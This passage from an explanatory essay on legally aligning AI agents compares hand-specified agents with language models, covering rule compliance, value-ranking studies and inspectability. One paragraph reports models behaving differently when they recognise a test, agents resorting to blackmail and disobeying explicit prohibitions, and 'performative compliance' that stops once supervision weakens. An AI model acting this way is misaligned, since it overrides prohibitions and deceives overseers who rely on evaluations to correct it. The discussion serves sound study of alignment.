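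Kolt and colleagues say that even if the law supplies the rules, designers must still choose whose law applies, which areas of it matter, how to interpret it, how certain compliance has to be, and how to enforce it. Three countries' laws may apply to an agent that runs on a server in Ireland and books a Spanish hotel for a Canadian. Kolt and colleagues also say that AI systems cannot yet make the complex moral judgements that some methods of interpretation require, though they expect improvement. They present legal alignment as a minimum standard to combine with other safeguards.

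### Recognising what a rule requires, and doing it

Language models have become much better at recognising what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But as Kolt and colleagues observe, most legal tests measure whether a model can perform legal tasks, and few measure whether an agent obeys the law while doing other tasks.

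In a hand-specified agent, the ability to work out what a rule forbids is hard to separate from the ability to follow it. Neufeld's supervisor, for example, blocked any move it had inferred was forbidden, as long as a permitted one remained. A language model, however, can correctly answer a question about a rule and then generate an action that breaks it.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied a related gap in 24 models. They asked each model to choose between two values at a time from a set of 16, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to choose an action in 3,000 written dilemmas. The researchers ranked the values from each set of choices and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

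The correlation depended heavily on which answers the models could give. For one large Llama model, it was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a value every time, and about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made few firm choices. Part of the apparent gap therefore comes from forcing models to choose when they have no settled preference.

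Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own ranking into its instructions and repeated the dilemmas. This made a few small models more consistent with their rankings but many others less so, including all the Claude models tested. Bench-Capon and Modgil's agent would apply such a ranking exactly, whereas a ranking in a prompt is only one of many influences on what a language model does. The dilemmas were written questions, so the study does not show how these models would act with real tools.

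Hernandez Delgado expects the gap to be worse for capable agents. She cites experiments in which models behaved differently when they recognised a test, and others in which agents resorted to blackmail and often disobeyed explicit prohibitions. She warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during evaluation and stops when supervision weakens. She argues that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason to think that obedience to law is easier to instil than any other value. She writes that even if everyone agreed the law was the better target, no robust method yet exists to guarantee obedience in advance.

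### What the designer gives up

A language model gives a designer a broader vocabulary but no priorities that an engineer can read. Kasenberg and Scheutz's cleaning robot, by contrast, has a table of weights that anyone inspecting it can read and object to. Zhang and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of scenarios to estimate which values 12 language models favoured, and their estimates apply only to those versions. Asking a model for its reasons only partly makes up for this, because Kolt and colleagues warn that written reasoning often fails to reflect what produced the output.

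Language models' answers are also less repeatable than those of hand-specified agents. The simulated car calculates the same probabilities whenever it receives the same observations, so an engineer who has checked a case knows the result until somebody changes the tables. Neufeld could even prove where in the maze Pac-Man might run out of permitted moves. Two language models trained on the same document can answer the same request differently, and an update to either may change its answer even if the document stays the same.

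Hybrid designs might recover some of this. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues describes efforts to combine language models with explicit diagrams of legal arguments, in which a person can check each step. It leaves open how far such formal rules are still necessary. PAVE contains a small version of the idea, because it records the legitimacy score and the threshold as numbers. However, Yehia and colleagues instruct the model to compare the two numbers, and the model could fail to follow that instruction. An engineer could enforce the comparison with one line of ordinary code. The legitimacy score would still come from the language model, and the decision in an emergency that nobody had described to it beforehand would depend on that score.
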